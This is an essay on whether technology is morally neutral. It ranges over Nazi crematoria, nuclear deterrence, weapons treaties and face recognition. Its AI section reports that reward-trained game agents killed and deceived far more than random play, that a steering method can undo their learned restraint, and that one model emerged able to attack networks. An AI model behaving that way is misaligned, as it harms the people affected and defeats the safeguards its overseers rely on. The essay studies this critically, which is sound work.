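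Speer's case is poor evidence about whether an object can be evil. In a 1944 memorandum to Hitler, he called his task "unpolitical", which is a claim about his job rather than about any object. Someone who thinks objects are morally neutral can still condemn him for running an arms industry with forced labour.

Speer's memoirs are more useful as evidence of how believing that technology is neutral can affect people. He wrote that he had exploited technicians' blind devotion to their work, and that they had no scruples about it because technology seemed morally neutral. If he was right, the belief is dangerous, but that doesn't make it false. Pitt sees a danger in the opposite belief, since people who blame machines may stop blaming themselves.

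Peterson and Spahn defend a position between these two, the Weak Neutrality Thesis. They hold that artifacts sometimes affect how we should judge an action, but are never moral agents and never responsible for their effects. The thesis fits the case of Topf & Sons quite well. Designing an oven for extermination is worse than designing one for a funeral home, but only people are guilty of it.

### From an evil thing to a duty not to build it

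Miller thinks that more is at stake than where to put the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the neutrality thesis is true, a death furnace is neither good nor bad, and only its use can be.
2. It is then permissible to build one in preparation for an emergency, and in a sufficiently extreme emergency it may be acceptable to use it.
3. If the thesis is false and Katz is right, gas chambers and furnaces for mass killing are inherently evil.
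4. People should not build inherently evil things, however pressing the circumstances.
5. So there are limits on what people may build that would not exist if the thesis were true.

Miller illustrates this with two imaginary emergencies. In one, most of the population has turned into flesh-eating zombies, and the survivors are considering death camps for them. In the other, from the television series *Torchwood: Miracle Day* (2011), people stop dying. Officials have secretly planned for this, and they build furnaces to burn those they consider unworthy of living, such as the extremely old or ill. Miller thinks nobody should build the furnaces in either case. He adds that the Nazis described Jews as subhuman, much as the characters in these stories might describe their victims. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that an emergency calls for a death camp.

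The zombie case is a less helpful test of neutrality because our answer seems to depend mostly on what zombies are, and little on the furnace. If they are mindless and about to eat everyone, killing them may be self-defence, and many people would accept a machine for doing it. If they are still persons who could be cured or confined, killing them all would be wrong with or without a machine.

Step 2 is also doubtful. A neutralist can say that engineers should refuse to build death camps because they can foresee that people will use them for murder. Miller replies that this is a weaker reason to refuse than the camps being evil in themselves, because if the camps were neutral, they would have to have good uses too, and those might outweigh the bad ones.

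This reply works against an engineer who decides only by adding up expected consequences. Sander shows how such an engineer could go wrong. In his letter he assumed that the SS was also approaching other oven makers. If a competitor was going to deliver equally good ovens, a refusal by Topf would have saved nobody, so Topf could expect to cause almost no harm by accepting the order. An objection to the oven itself would not depend on what competitors did.

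But the neutrality thesis is about where values are, and it does not commit anyone to adding up consequences. A neutralist can hold that nobody may knowingly supply murderers with the means to kill, even if someone else would supply them anyway. That rule forbids the death camps as firmly as Miller does. Miller's comparison with slavery fits the neutralist's view, because slavery is a practice and neutralists have never denied that practices can be evil.

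A neutral object, one with no values of its own, might still have only terrible uses in the world as it is. People can always imagine a decent use for a gas chamber, but a use that nobody will make of it deserves almost no weight. Miller's reply therefore fails where no decent use is realistic, because nothing outweighs the foreseeable murder.

The two views differ over things that will probably never be used. Suppose a government orders a death camp as a precaution, and the engineers have excellent reasons to believe nobody will ever run it. The expected harm is small, so a neutralist needs another objection, such as the government's willingness to kill under certain conditions, or the chance that a later government will be worse. Miller can object to the camp without these further reasons. In practice, the worry about later governments is strong, since buildings often outlast the people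 who ordered them.

Miller's more direct prohibition depends on step 4, and he does not fully explain why a bad value in an object can never be outweighed. He thinks that dividers on a city bench embody hostility to homeless people. But hardly anyone would call it forbidden to install one such bench if doing so would save a thousand lives. The absolute ban on death camps seems to come from the enormity of mass murder, which a neutralist can recognise too.

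Engineers who follow Miller's advice and find a value in a design still have to judge whether it is good, and they can get that wrong. What the Nazi engineers were making was good according to their own ideology. Katz (2011), in *The Nazi Engineers*, asks how engineers can know that the values they embody in their products are good, and calls this the fundamental issue in engineering ethics.

### Building, holding and firing the bomb

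The bomb is a harder case than the camps because governments can use it without killing anyone. A government may deter an attack by threatening to retaliate with its bombs, and the threat has worked if nobody fires. Since 1945, governments have used nuclear weapons to threaten retaliation but have not detonated one in war.

Deterrence makes Miller's test hard to apply. Destroying a city is clearly a value-laden function, and a warhead needs certain physical features to do it. But deterrence requires the same features, since a bomb that could not destroy a city would not deter anyone. The bomb does not pass the test if deterrence is a reasonable justification for those features, but it probably does if deterrence is indefensible because it consists of threatening to kill civilians. Anyone applying the test therefore has to decide whether deterrence is an acceptable use of the bomb before judging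 the bomb itself.

Firing the bomb is the easiest stage to judge. A bomb dropped on a city kills enormous numbers of people who threaten nobody, and a neutralist can condemn that as readily as anyone else. That objection doesn't apply to every detonation, because a strike on warships far out at sea might kill no civilians.

Some objections to holding the bomb do not depend on anyone firing it. A threat is credible only if officers are ready to carry it out, so the government has to prepare people to kill millions on command. Someone who thinks it wrong to intend mass murder, even conditionally, will object to this on principle, however well deterrence works. Others who accept the threat as long as it prevents war may still worry about accidents, theft or a reckless leader. Those objections are contingent, because better safeguards or better leaders would weaken them. The authoritarian chain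 of command that Winner describes also comes with holding the bomb, since a country needs it until it dismantles its last one.

Building is the hardest to judge separately. Many of the scientists who worked on the American bomb during the Second World War feared that Germany would get one first. According to Miller, this kind of emergency cannot justify building an inherently evil thing. If the bomb is inherently evil, then the scientists should have refused to build it even if Germany had been close to success, which is hard to accept. The same conclusion is easy to accept about death camps, partly because building a death camp cannot deter an enemy from running one.

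The case against building the bomb therefore depends much more on what its builders can expect to happen afterwards. They give their government a weapon it may keep for decades, under leaders they cannot choose, and give rival governments a reason to want one too. These are serious reasons to refuse, and they may be decisive where no enemy is close to having a bomb. But they are judgements about expected use, and a scientist in 1942 could reasonably have weighed them differently from one asked to build another bomb after Germany's defeat.

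## Agents trained in text games: whether a learned model can carry values

Somebody drew Robert Moses's low bridges, so people who suspected his motives could look for a plan. An AI model has no such drawing, because its developers choose the data and write the training procedure, but the procedure adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that determine the output, and nobody decides what each number should do.

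A **designed capability** is one the developers aimed for. An **emergent capability** is a by-product of training for something else, and it may surprise the developers. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Van de Poel argues that self-learning makes AI systems harder to control than older systems and more prone to unintended consequences. This is a problem for both sides of the older debate. Critics who look for a value in the designer's intentions may not find one, and neutralists can no longer compare the artifact to a passive slab of concrete, because some AI systems choose between actions without a person approving each choice.

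### Turning Pitt's definition against him

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, accept Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement that motivates action. They argue that an artificial agent, a system that pursues a goal in some environment without constant supervision, does something quite similar to endorsing, unlike a bridge. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has the goal of winning, so it ranks the possible moves and plays the one most likely to win. Swoboda and Lauwaert conclude that if developers can make moral considerations part of such a ranking, and the agent reliably chooses accordingly, then it embodies those moral values. One such agent would refute the claim that technology is necessarily neutral.

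Swoboda and Lauwaert distinguish explicit moral agents, which contain some model of morality that they use to compare options, from machines that only behave well. A cash machine gives customers the right amount of money, but it only follows instructions and has no representation of honesty. This example comes from the philosopher James Moor, who calls such a machine an implicit moral agent. Swoboda and Lauwaert don't claim that explicit agents have consciousness or beliefs.

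### The games and the two methods

The evidence comes from experiments that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, using MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games. The player reads a scene, picks one of several actions and gets a new scene that depends on the choice. In one game, a villain named Sir Percy Renfrew points a rifle at the player just as an ally arrives. The player can shoot him, grab the rifle or kick his legs away. Eliminating Renfrew is one of the game's achievements, so an agent that has learned only to collect achievements will tend to shoot.

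Pan's team labelled the scenes and actions for thirteen kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, stealing, manipulation and spying. They could then count how often each agent did these things. The labels are fairly crude, since a white lie counts as deception.

The first method, an **artificial conscience**, works on agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent estimates a value Q for each action *a* in each scene *s*, which is roughly the reward it can expect from taking that action. The conscience is a separate language model. Its developers trained it on everyday moral situations, together with people's judgements of them, and it scores how bad each action is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent's estimate falls by a penalty λ:

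Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that shooting Renfrew is worth 10 and kicking him is worth 7. If the conscience penalizes shooting by 5 and doesn't penalize kicking, shooting falls to 5 and the agent kicks him instead. If shooting were worth 15 before the penalty, the agent would still shoot. The conscience therefore makes harmful actions less attractive without forbidding them.

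The second method, **ethical prompting**, works on language models, which can play by reading the scene and naming an action. The researchers added a paragraph to GPT-4's instructions, telling it to be altruistic, to avoid lying, stealing and harming others, and not to be greedy for power.

### What changed

By Swoboda and Lauwaert's count, the agent with a conscience behaved better than the plain agent in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the conscience's training examples did not clearly mark white lies as wrong, and that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical option. GPT-4 with the ethical prompt did better in every category except deception, where it did slightly worse. The researchers had also told the best-behaved version not to care about achievements.

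These counts show the direction of the changes but not their size. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports sizes from a newer run on ten of the games, with Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, in place of GPT-4. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and wrongdoing on a scale where a player who picks actions at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
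|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trial-and-error agent | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| The same with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 81 | 107 |
| Llama 2 with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 |

The conscience removed about nine-tenths of the trial-and-error agent's excess wrongdoing over random play, while lowering its reward by only two percentage points. This time it reduced wrongdoing in all ten categories measured, including deception and trespassing, so the earlier failures in those two may have depended on the games or the training run.

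The agent with a conscience still committed slightly more violations than a player choosing at random. Much of the remaining harm was avoidable, because an agent with access to the true labels reduced killing to 30. The Llama 2 results are weaker evidence, because the model scored barely more points than the random player and, with ten playthroughs per agent, the drop from 104 to 97 may be partly chance.

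Mujtaba and colleagues also developed a way to steer a trained agent without retraining it. They found that the same technique could undo much of the restraint an agent had learned from its conscience.

### A value in the model, or only steered behaviour

It is hard to argue that the ethical prompt put a value into GPT-4. Deleting the prompt would restore the original agent, and a prompt recommending ruthlessness would probably have worked too. GPT-4 can apply moral words to new scenes, and that ability can serve either instruction. If a developer builds the prompt into a product and users cannot change it, it seems reasonable to say that the value belongs to the whole system, including the prompt, but that does not place it in the learned model.

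The artificial conscience is a better candidate for carrying values. Its developers trained it to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and its penalties shape what the agent learns to do. Other people can later reverse this effect, but that doesn't show that the model carried no value, just as raising Moses's bridges wouldn't show that they had never kept out buses.

Swoboda and Lauwaert seem to rely on two different tests, though. The first counts a technology as not neutral if its design gives good reason to expect results in line with a value. The game scores are evidence about this, but a sea dike or a cash machine built not to shortchange customers would also pass, so the test isn't specific to AI. The second requires an internal representation of morality, which the cash machine lacks. The scores can't show that the agents have one, because they record only what the agents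 did. The evidence for it is how the developers built the conscience.

Pitt could also deny that ranking actions means endorsing anything. A spreadsheet can rank flights by price without preferring cheap ones. Miller defines a value more broadly, as any basis for ranking states of affairs, and the agent has values almost automatically under that definition. The experiments cannot settle which definition is right.

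Swoboda and Lauwaert believe that if the neutrality thesis were true, aligning AI with human values would be conceptually impossible. This seems too strong, because a neutralist can accept that developers make agents behave as people's values require while denying that the values are in the agents.

### Intended, embodied and realized values

Van de Poel has extended the designed-properties account, on which a sea dike embodies safety, to AI systems. He distinguishes three things:

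- **Intended values** are the ones the designers aim for.
- **Realized values** are the ones that actually result when people use the system.
- **Embodied values** are the ones that the designers intended and that proper use of the system promotes because they designed it to.

A badly made pacemaker has health as its intended value but does not embody it. A single crash does not show that a self-driving car fails to embody safety, because misuse or a freak event may have caused the crash. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to 43 conference papers on trustworthy AI.

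For the game agent with a conscience, the intended value is avoiding harm. The realized value is what happens in actual playthroughs, and in the newer run the agent committed 106 violations for every 100 by a random player. Whether the agent embodies the intended value depends on whether the conscience reduces harm when the agent runs as planned. The comparison with the plain agent suggests that it does, because the conscience is the main difference between them. The agent therefore embodies the value of limiting harm to some extent, but calling it an agent that avoids harm would be an overstatement.

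The plain agent killed far more often than a random player, though its designers intended only that it should score points. On van de Poel's account, it does not embody cruelty. He says that in similar cases, such as a recommender system that happens to spread falsehoods, the technology fails to embody a good value. Once the harm occurs systematically, the designers acquire a duty to redesign the technology.

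He adds that, unlike a bridge, an agent that keeps learning after release may stop promoting the value its designers gave it, which he calls disembodying the value. Designers therefore have to keep checking the agent.

### Political leanings without a stated plan

Most values in a language model probably come from something less deliberate than an artificial conscience. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues measured some of these values in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026). They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. This method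 avoids asking a model directly for its political opinions, which tends to produce inconsistent answers.

American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from each other: Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was relatively more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the specific rankings may be out of date.

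Buyl and colleagues mention a purpose of this kind for only one of the 19, the German model Teuken, whose makers wanted it to reflect European values better than models centred on English. The study could not identify the causes for the others because companies disclose too little about how they build their models. The word "reflect" in the title therefore describes a resemblance and isn't evidence that anybody planned it. Buyl and colleagues also decline to call any model biased, since they doubt that a neutral standpoint exists. One of them, Tijl De Bie, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be small in isolation but matter given how widely people use these models.

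A later experiment suggests that some of the leanings enter during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that merely continues text into a chatbot. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after this stage, asking them which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. In six of the seven, post-training moved the answers towards favouring the developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China, though that was by far the largest pro-China shift. Chance alone would produce a result of six out of seven fairly often, and the models may have had leanings before post-training that the questions failed to bring out. Still, the result makes it harder for a company to blame the leanings entirely on the internet text it trained on.

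These leanings also seem harder to remove than GPT-4's good behaviour was to add. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that simple instructions to be unbiased had only a limited effect. A tendency that persists when the instructions change is more plausibly part of the model than one that lasts only as long as the prompt, even if nobody intended it. It is still not an embodied value on van de Poel's account, though it could be on an affordance account.

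### Acquired preferences

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values". Living things must keep themselves alive, and natural selection has given them ways to tell what helps them from what harms them. A thirsty animal looks for water, and it spits out bitter food before it can be poisoned. According to Heylighen, an AI system whose electricity fails stops without acting to restore the supply. Its goals come from its users, and nothing in a prompt is good or bad for the system itself.

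This is a plausible account of how AI differs from animals, but it does little to support the neutralist. Heylighen grants that language models absorb human values from text and can imitate human value judgements very well. He defines values in general as systematic preferences, which the models in Buyl's study appear to have. He argues that the models' preferences are not rooted in a need to survive.

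Critics of neutrality thought that Moses had built a preference into the low bridges, though nobody in that dispute thought that the bridges themselves cared who reached the beach. A preference that a model acquires from its developers or its data can affect other people in much the same way, even if the model has no values of its own. Swoboda and Lauwaert wanted to show that an AI agent can have values in nearly the sense that people do. Heylighen's argument does help Pitt against them, because the game agents endorse nothing if endorsing something requires having a stake in it.

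### Abilities that emerged and stayed

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company had not explicitly trained it to break into computer systems, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, partly because of these abilities, but knowingly kept a model that had them.

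"By design" can reasonably cover more than the original plan. Van de Poel allows that people can redesign a thing by adopting a new plan for its use, without physically altering it. If a company discovers a skill in its model and then offers the model to customers for finding security flaws, the skill has acquired a function, whatever its origin. It would still be misleading to say that Anthropic designed the hacking skill the way Topf & Sons designed ovens for Auschwitz.

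A company may also keep a skill it would rather not have, as a known side effect, because removing it would damage the coding ability that customers want. The company has to justify keeping the skill, but keeping it is not evidence of a wrongful purpose. The relevant complaint is expected misuse, which is stronger after the discovery because the company can no longer say it did not know. If nobody could use a capability without wronging someone, the objection to it would be the same whether it had emerged or been planned.

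A standard based only on knowledge would reward companies for not testing their models. A developer that never tested its model for hacking skills could truthfully say it had not knowingly kept any. "Knowingly kept" therefore has to include abilities that reasonable testing would have found.

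## Blinding lasers, chemical weapons and landmines: how law bans a thing or a purpose

Governments have been deciding which weapons are bad in themselves since at least 1868, when a group of mostly European states gave up small exploding bullets. They reasoned that an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so an exploding one only adds to the suffering. They objected to the bullet itself, even if the soldier who fired it had a lawful target. Much of the law of war deals instead with terrible uses of acceptable weapons.

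### Weapons unlawful by nature

Modern law treats a weapon as unlawful by nature if soldiers cannot direct it at a military target or confine its effects to one. For example, in the Second World War Japan released balloons carrying bombs and let the wind take them across the Pacific, with no way of choosing whom they hit. A weapon is also unlawful by nature if it causes injuries worse than its military purpose requires. Fragments that X-rays cannot detect do this, because they make surgery harder without doing more to stop the soldier.

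People can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully. A soldier who fires a rifle into a crowd of civilians commits a war crime, but the rifle remains a lawful weapon.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider how the army expects to use the weapon. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, because almost any weapon would fail that test. If the law would forbid every use, the state has no lawful reason to field the weapon. If it would forbid only some uses, the state can adopt the weapon and restrict its use through orders and training. The main weakness is that each government reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result.

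General tests also leave plenty of room for argument, so governments have negotiated treaties about particular weapons. Three of these treaties define the weapon in quite different ways:

| Treaty | What makes something a banned weapon | What parties may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Its designers meant it to blind people permanently | Use or transfer it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Its holder intends a toxic chemical for a forbidden purpose, or its makers designed a munition or equipment for such a chemical | Develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use it |
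| Mine ban (1997) | By design, a person sets it off by touching or approaching it | Develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use it |

The laser protocol defines a weapon by its design but lets parties build and store it. So the way a treaty defines a weapon doesn't determine how much the treaty forbids people to do with it.

### Lasers designed to blind

The United States at first opposed any ban on blinding lasers. In January 1995 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, argued that a ban would hamper legitimate battlefield lasers and that this outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. His worry was reasonable because armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the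 retina that sees fine detail.

Nine months later, delegates in Vienna agreed on wording that largely met this objection. The protocol covers any laser weapon specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if it has other uses in combat. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the ban by making a blinding weapon that also measures distances. Miller's test for embodied values, by contrast, might exempt such a weapon, because measuring distances could reasonably justify its features.

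The protocol allows blindness as a side effect of the legitimate use of other lasers, although parties must take feasible precautions against it. It does not cover weapons that only dazzle people temporarily. It protects only "unenhanced vision" (the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses), so a laser meant to blind people looking through binoculars seems to fall outside the ban. The hardest case is a soldier who deliberately blinds someone with a rangefinder. Because the rangefinder was not designed to blind, a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the general rule against needless suffering.

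The protocol doesn't provide for inspectors, and they would learn little from the beam alone, since a rangefinder and a blinding weapon can emit similar light. An aiming system that searches for human eyes would be much better evidence of purpose. So would a contract or training manual that mentions blinding, and as with the ovens of Topf & Sons, such documents might be the clearest proof.

No army is known to have fought with lasers built to blind since states adopted the protocol banning them in 1995. It is hard to say how much the protocol contributed to this, because armies may not have wanted these weapons very badly. States also adopted it before the weapons were in wide use, when few armies had anything to give up.

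### Chlorine in a waterworks and in a shell

Chemical weapons are harder to define by design because industry needs many poisons. A list of banned chemicals would have to leave out the useful ones, and it would miss any nerve agent invented later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses the **general purpose criterion**. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and this exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against poisons, and law enforcement. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't depend on their toxicity, such as for rocket fuel.

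A waterworks that disinfects drinking water with chlorine has a peaceful purpose. If it uses ten tonnes a year and keeps two tonnes in a shed, the type and quantity both fit that purpose, so the chlorine isn't a weapon. But if inspectors found two hundred tonnes, water treatment wouldn't explain the amount, and they could suspect a weapons stockpile even if nobody had filled a shell.

If an army puts the same chlorine in a shell, the gas becomes a chemical weapon because of how the army intends to use it. The shell is also a chemical weapon, because its makers specifically designed it to release the gas. The definition covers these parts "together or separately", so even an empty shell counts. If soldiers instead plan to drop an ordinary chlorine cylinder from the waterworks on a town, they have no specially designed munition, but the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon as soon as they intend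 it for the attack.

Tear gas can be lawful or unlawful depending on who uses it and against whom. Police may use it against rioters. But parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare" (treaty text from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament), so soldiers may not throw it into an enemy trench.

The exception for law enforcement is probably the weakest part of the definition. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an opioid gas, and more than 120 hostages died. It took the parties until 2021 to decide that the exception doesn't cover spraying chemicals of this kind.

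Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, the convention uses lists of chemicals to decide what to inspect. The drafters chose these chemicals for their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial usefulness, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions*. Schedule 1, the strictest list, contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and even these remain lawful in small amounts for purposes such as medical research. Chlorine is not on any of the lists. Parties can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes a network of independent laboratories that analyse samples off-site. A laboratory can identify a chemical, but to judge why somebody had it, inspectors have to compare the quantity, the equipment and the records with the holder's explanation.

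Software would be harder to inspect by quantity. Inspectors would have reason to ask why a small town had two hundred tonnes of chlorine, but a single copy of an AI model can be used any number of times for both harmless and harmful purposes.

The ban on chemical weapons has a mixed record. By July 2023 governments had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syrians needed chlorine to clean their water, so nobody could have prevented the attack by confiscating all of it.

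### A mine that its victim sets off

The 1997 mine ban (the Ottawa Treaty) applies mostly regardless of purpose. Article 2, in the text reprinted by the National Academies Press, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will injure or kill someone. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer such mines. As a small exception, they may keep some to train people to find and clear mines.

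The definition is based on how a mine is triggered because that determines who gets hurt. According to a guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), soldiers have to aim and fire most weapons, whereas victims set off mines themselves by stepping on them or disturbing a tripwire. By then, the soldier who laid the mine may be miles away, or the war may have ended years earlier.

So a mine with a tripwire is illegal, but the same explosive is legal if a soldier watches the ground and presses a button. The Latvian parliament's statement *Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention* (Saeima) accordingly describes the mines Latvia had given up as "non-command detonated". The definition also covers a homemade bomb, which the ICRC (2019) treats as an anti-personnel mine if its victim sets it off, as with a tripwire.

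The treaty does not ban mines designed to destroy vehicles, even if they have an anti-handling device, which explodes when somebody tampers with the mine (Mine Action Review, *Anti-Personnel Mine*). Governments disagree about vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person could set them off by accident. According to an ICRC overview (2006), most governments that have taken a position think the treaty bans these mines, but several do not. The disagreement is over whether to judge a mine by what it will do, as the majority does, or by what it was designed for.

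Apart from such cases, an inspector who understands fuses can usually tell fairly easily from the mine itself whether a footstep will set it off, without asking what the army planned to do with it.

### Five countries leave

The mine ban worked well for a long time among the countries that joined it. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Russia, China and the United States never joined. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and that about 84% of them were civilians.

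Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. No other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost as many members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five countries cited the threat from Russia. The treaty still has 162 member states.

Lithuania gave the most detailed military case in its notice, the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It expects mines to slow an invasion, strengthen other barriers and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically. It also points out that Ukraine's membership of the treaty did not stop Russia from mining Ukraine. Estonia was more tentative. In its note, the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), it calls withdrawal "limited and proportionate" and assumes that mines could help considerably in combination with other weapons. Finland gave only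 a short explanation, in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), about preparing for long and large-scale warfare.

Poland objected to being bound by the landmine ban treaty when Russia was not. In June 2025, it told the other parties that "Effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". In its formal notice, in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), it complained that an enemy could exploit its "legal and moral restraint" but added that "Our values remain unchanged". Poland now plans to manufacture mines and may lay them along its eastern border, according to Kyiv Post's *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border*.

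Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20, a country that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains in the treaty until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The suspension law relied on the changed-circumstances article of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). In December the other parties rejected the suspension, affirming that the treaty does not allow it, according to Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines*. A ban that lapsed whenever a war began would be of little use, though the rule looks harsh towards a country under invasion.

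### Whether military need can undo the ban

Human Rights Watch calls mines unacceptable because of their "inherently indiscriminate nature" and the lasting harm they do to civilians. If mines are indiscriminate by nature, the five countries have gained nothing legally by leaving the treaty, because the general rule against indiscriminate weapons still binds them. All five have promised to keep obeying the law of war, and as parties to Additional Protocol I, they should carry out an Article 36 review before they bring mines back.

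Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave these countries a stronger reason to want mines, but mines still can't distinguish a soldier from a child. These countries therefore have to argue that mines are not indiscriminate by nature. Lithuania does so in effect by promising fences, warning signs, military monitoring and careful records. If these precautions work, the objection to mines depends on how they are used, and a government can consistently weigh it against the danger of invasion.

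Lithuania has some legal support for this position. A separate 1996 protocol on mines, which Lithuania still accepts, allows armies to use them under conditions that include marking and recording. The preamble to the 1997 treaty cites the general rules about civilians and needless suffering, but it doesn't state that every minefield would break them. One can read the treaty as a judgement that armies would never follow the conditions reliably enough, so only a complete ban would protect people.

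## Face recognition and emotion recognition

The purpose of face recognition software is much less clear than that of a landmine, because the same program can unlock its owner's phone or pick a protester out of a crowd. Anyone who wants to ban face recognition therefore has to decide which capabilities to ban. Emotion recognition software, which estimates what people feel from their faces or voices, raises a different problem because it may not have the capability its sellers advertise.

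### How a camera recognises a face

A face recognition system finds a face in an image and uses a neural network to turn it into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person, until pictures of the same person usually produce similar vectors and pictures of different people usually don't. Most of the numbers in a modern vector have no simple meaning, although news reports such as South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* often describe them as measurements like the distance between the eyes and the nose. That description was roughly true of early systems.

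The system then compares two vectors, *a* and *b*, and gives them a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Two photographs of the same person hardly ever score exactly 1, because people age and the light changes. Whoever runs the system therefore has to choose a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score is above it. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police want but also raises more false alarms.

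Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the face presented and the vector the owner stored when setting up the phone. Police who scan a crowd compare every passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, which gives the system many more chances to be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons. That is good enough for a phone. But with 10,000 people on the watchlist, about 1% of passers-by who are not on the list would match someone who is, and a crowd of 100,000 would set off about a thousand false alarms. To get down to one false alarm per 10,000 faces, the police would need a threshold strict enough that only one comparison in a hundred million gave a false match.

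Consent and the consequences of a mistake differ too. A phone's owner has agreed to the comparison, and if the phone fails to recognise her, she can type a passcode. People in a crowd have usually not agreed to be compared, and a false match may lead an officer to stop them.

### Four wanted people and ten false alarms

Suppose the police scan 100,000 faces in a day, and five of them belong to people on the watchlist. The system detects 80% of people on the watchlist, so it finds four of the five. It also raises one false alarm per 10,000 faces, or about ten in all. About 71% of the 14 alerts are therefore wrong. People on the watchlist are so rare in the crowd that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces more false alerts than correct ones.

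If engineers cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one per million faces, without missing more wanted people, the police would still get four correct alerts a day but a false one only about every ten days. Roughly 98% of alerts would then be right. Someone who objected to the system only because it led officers to stop innocent people would have much less reason to object.

Even with the improvement, the police scan the faces of the other 99,995 people without suspecting them of anything. The improvement may also encourage the police to scan more. At the old error rate, a thousand cameras with crowds of this size would produce 10,000 false alarms a day, probably more than officers could check. At the new rate, they would produce about a hundred. The police could also accept the old error rate and make the watchlist a hundred times longer, since false alarms increase roughly in proportion to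 the number of names on it. A list of 10,000 serious suspects could grow to a million people, including some with unpaid fines. Errors had limited how widely the police could use the system, so reducing them strengthens the objection from power even as it weakens the objection from error.

### What police forces have reported

Police now report far fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 faces. The figures for London are in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, and those for Western Australia are in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) and Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate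 drop* cover two smaller deployments.

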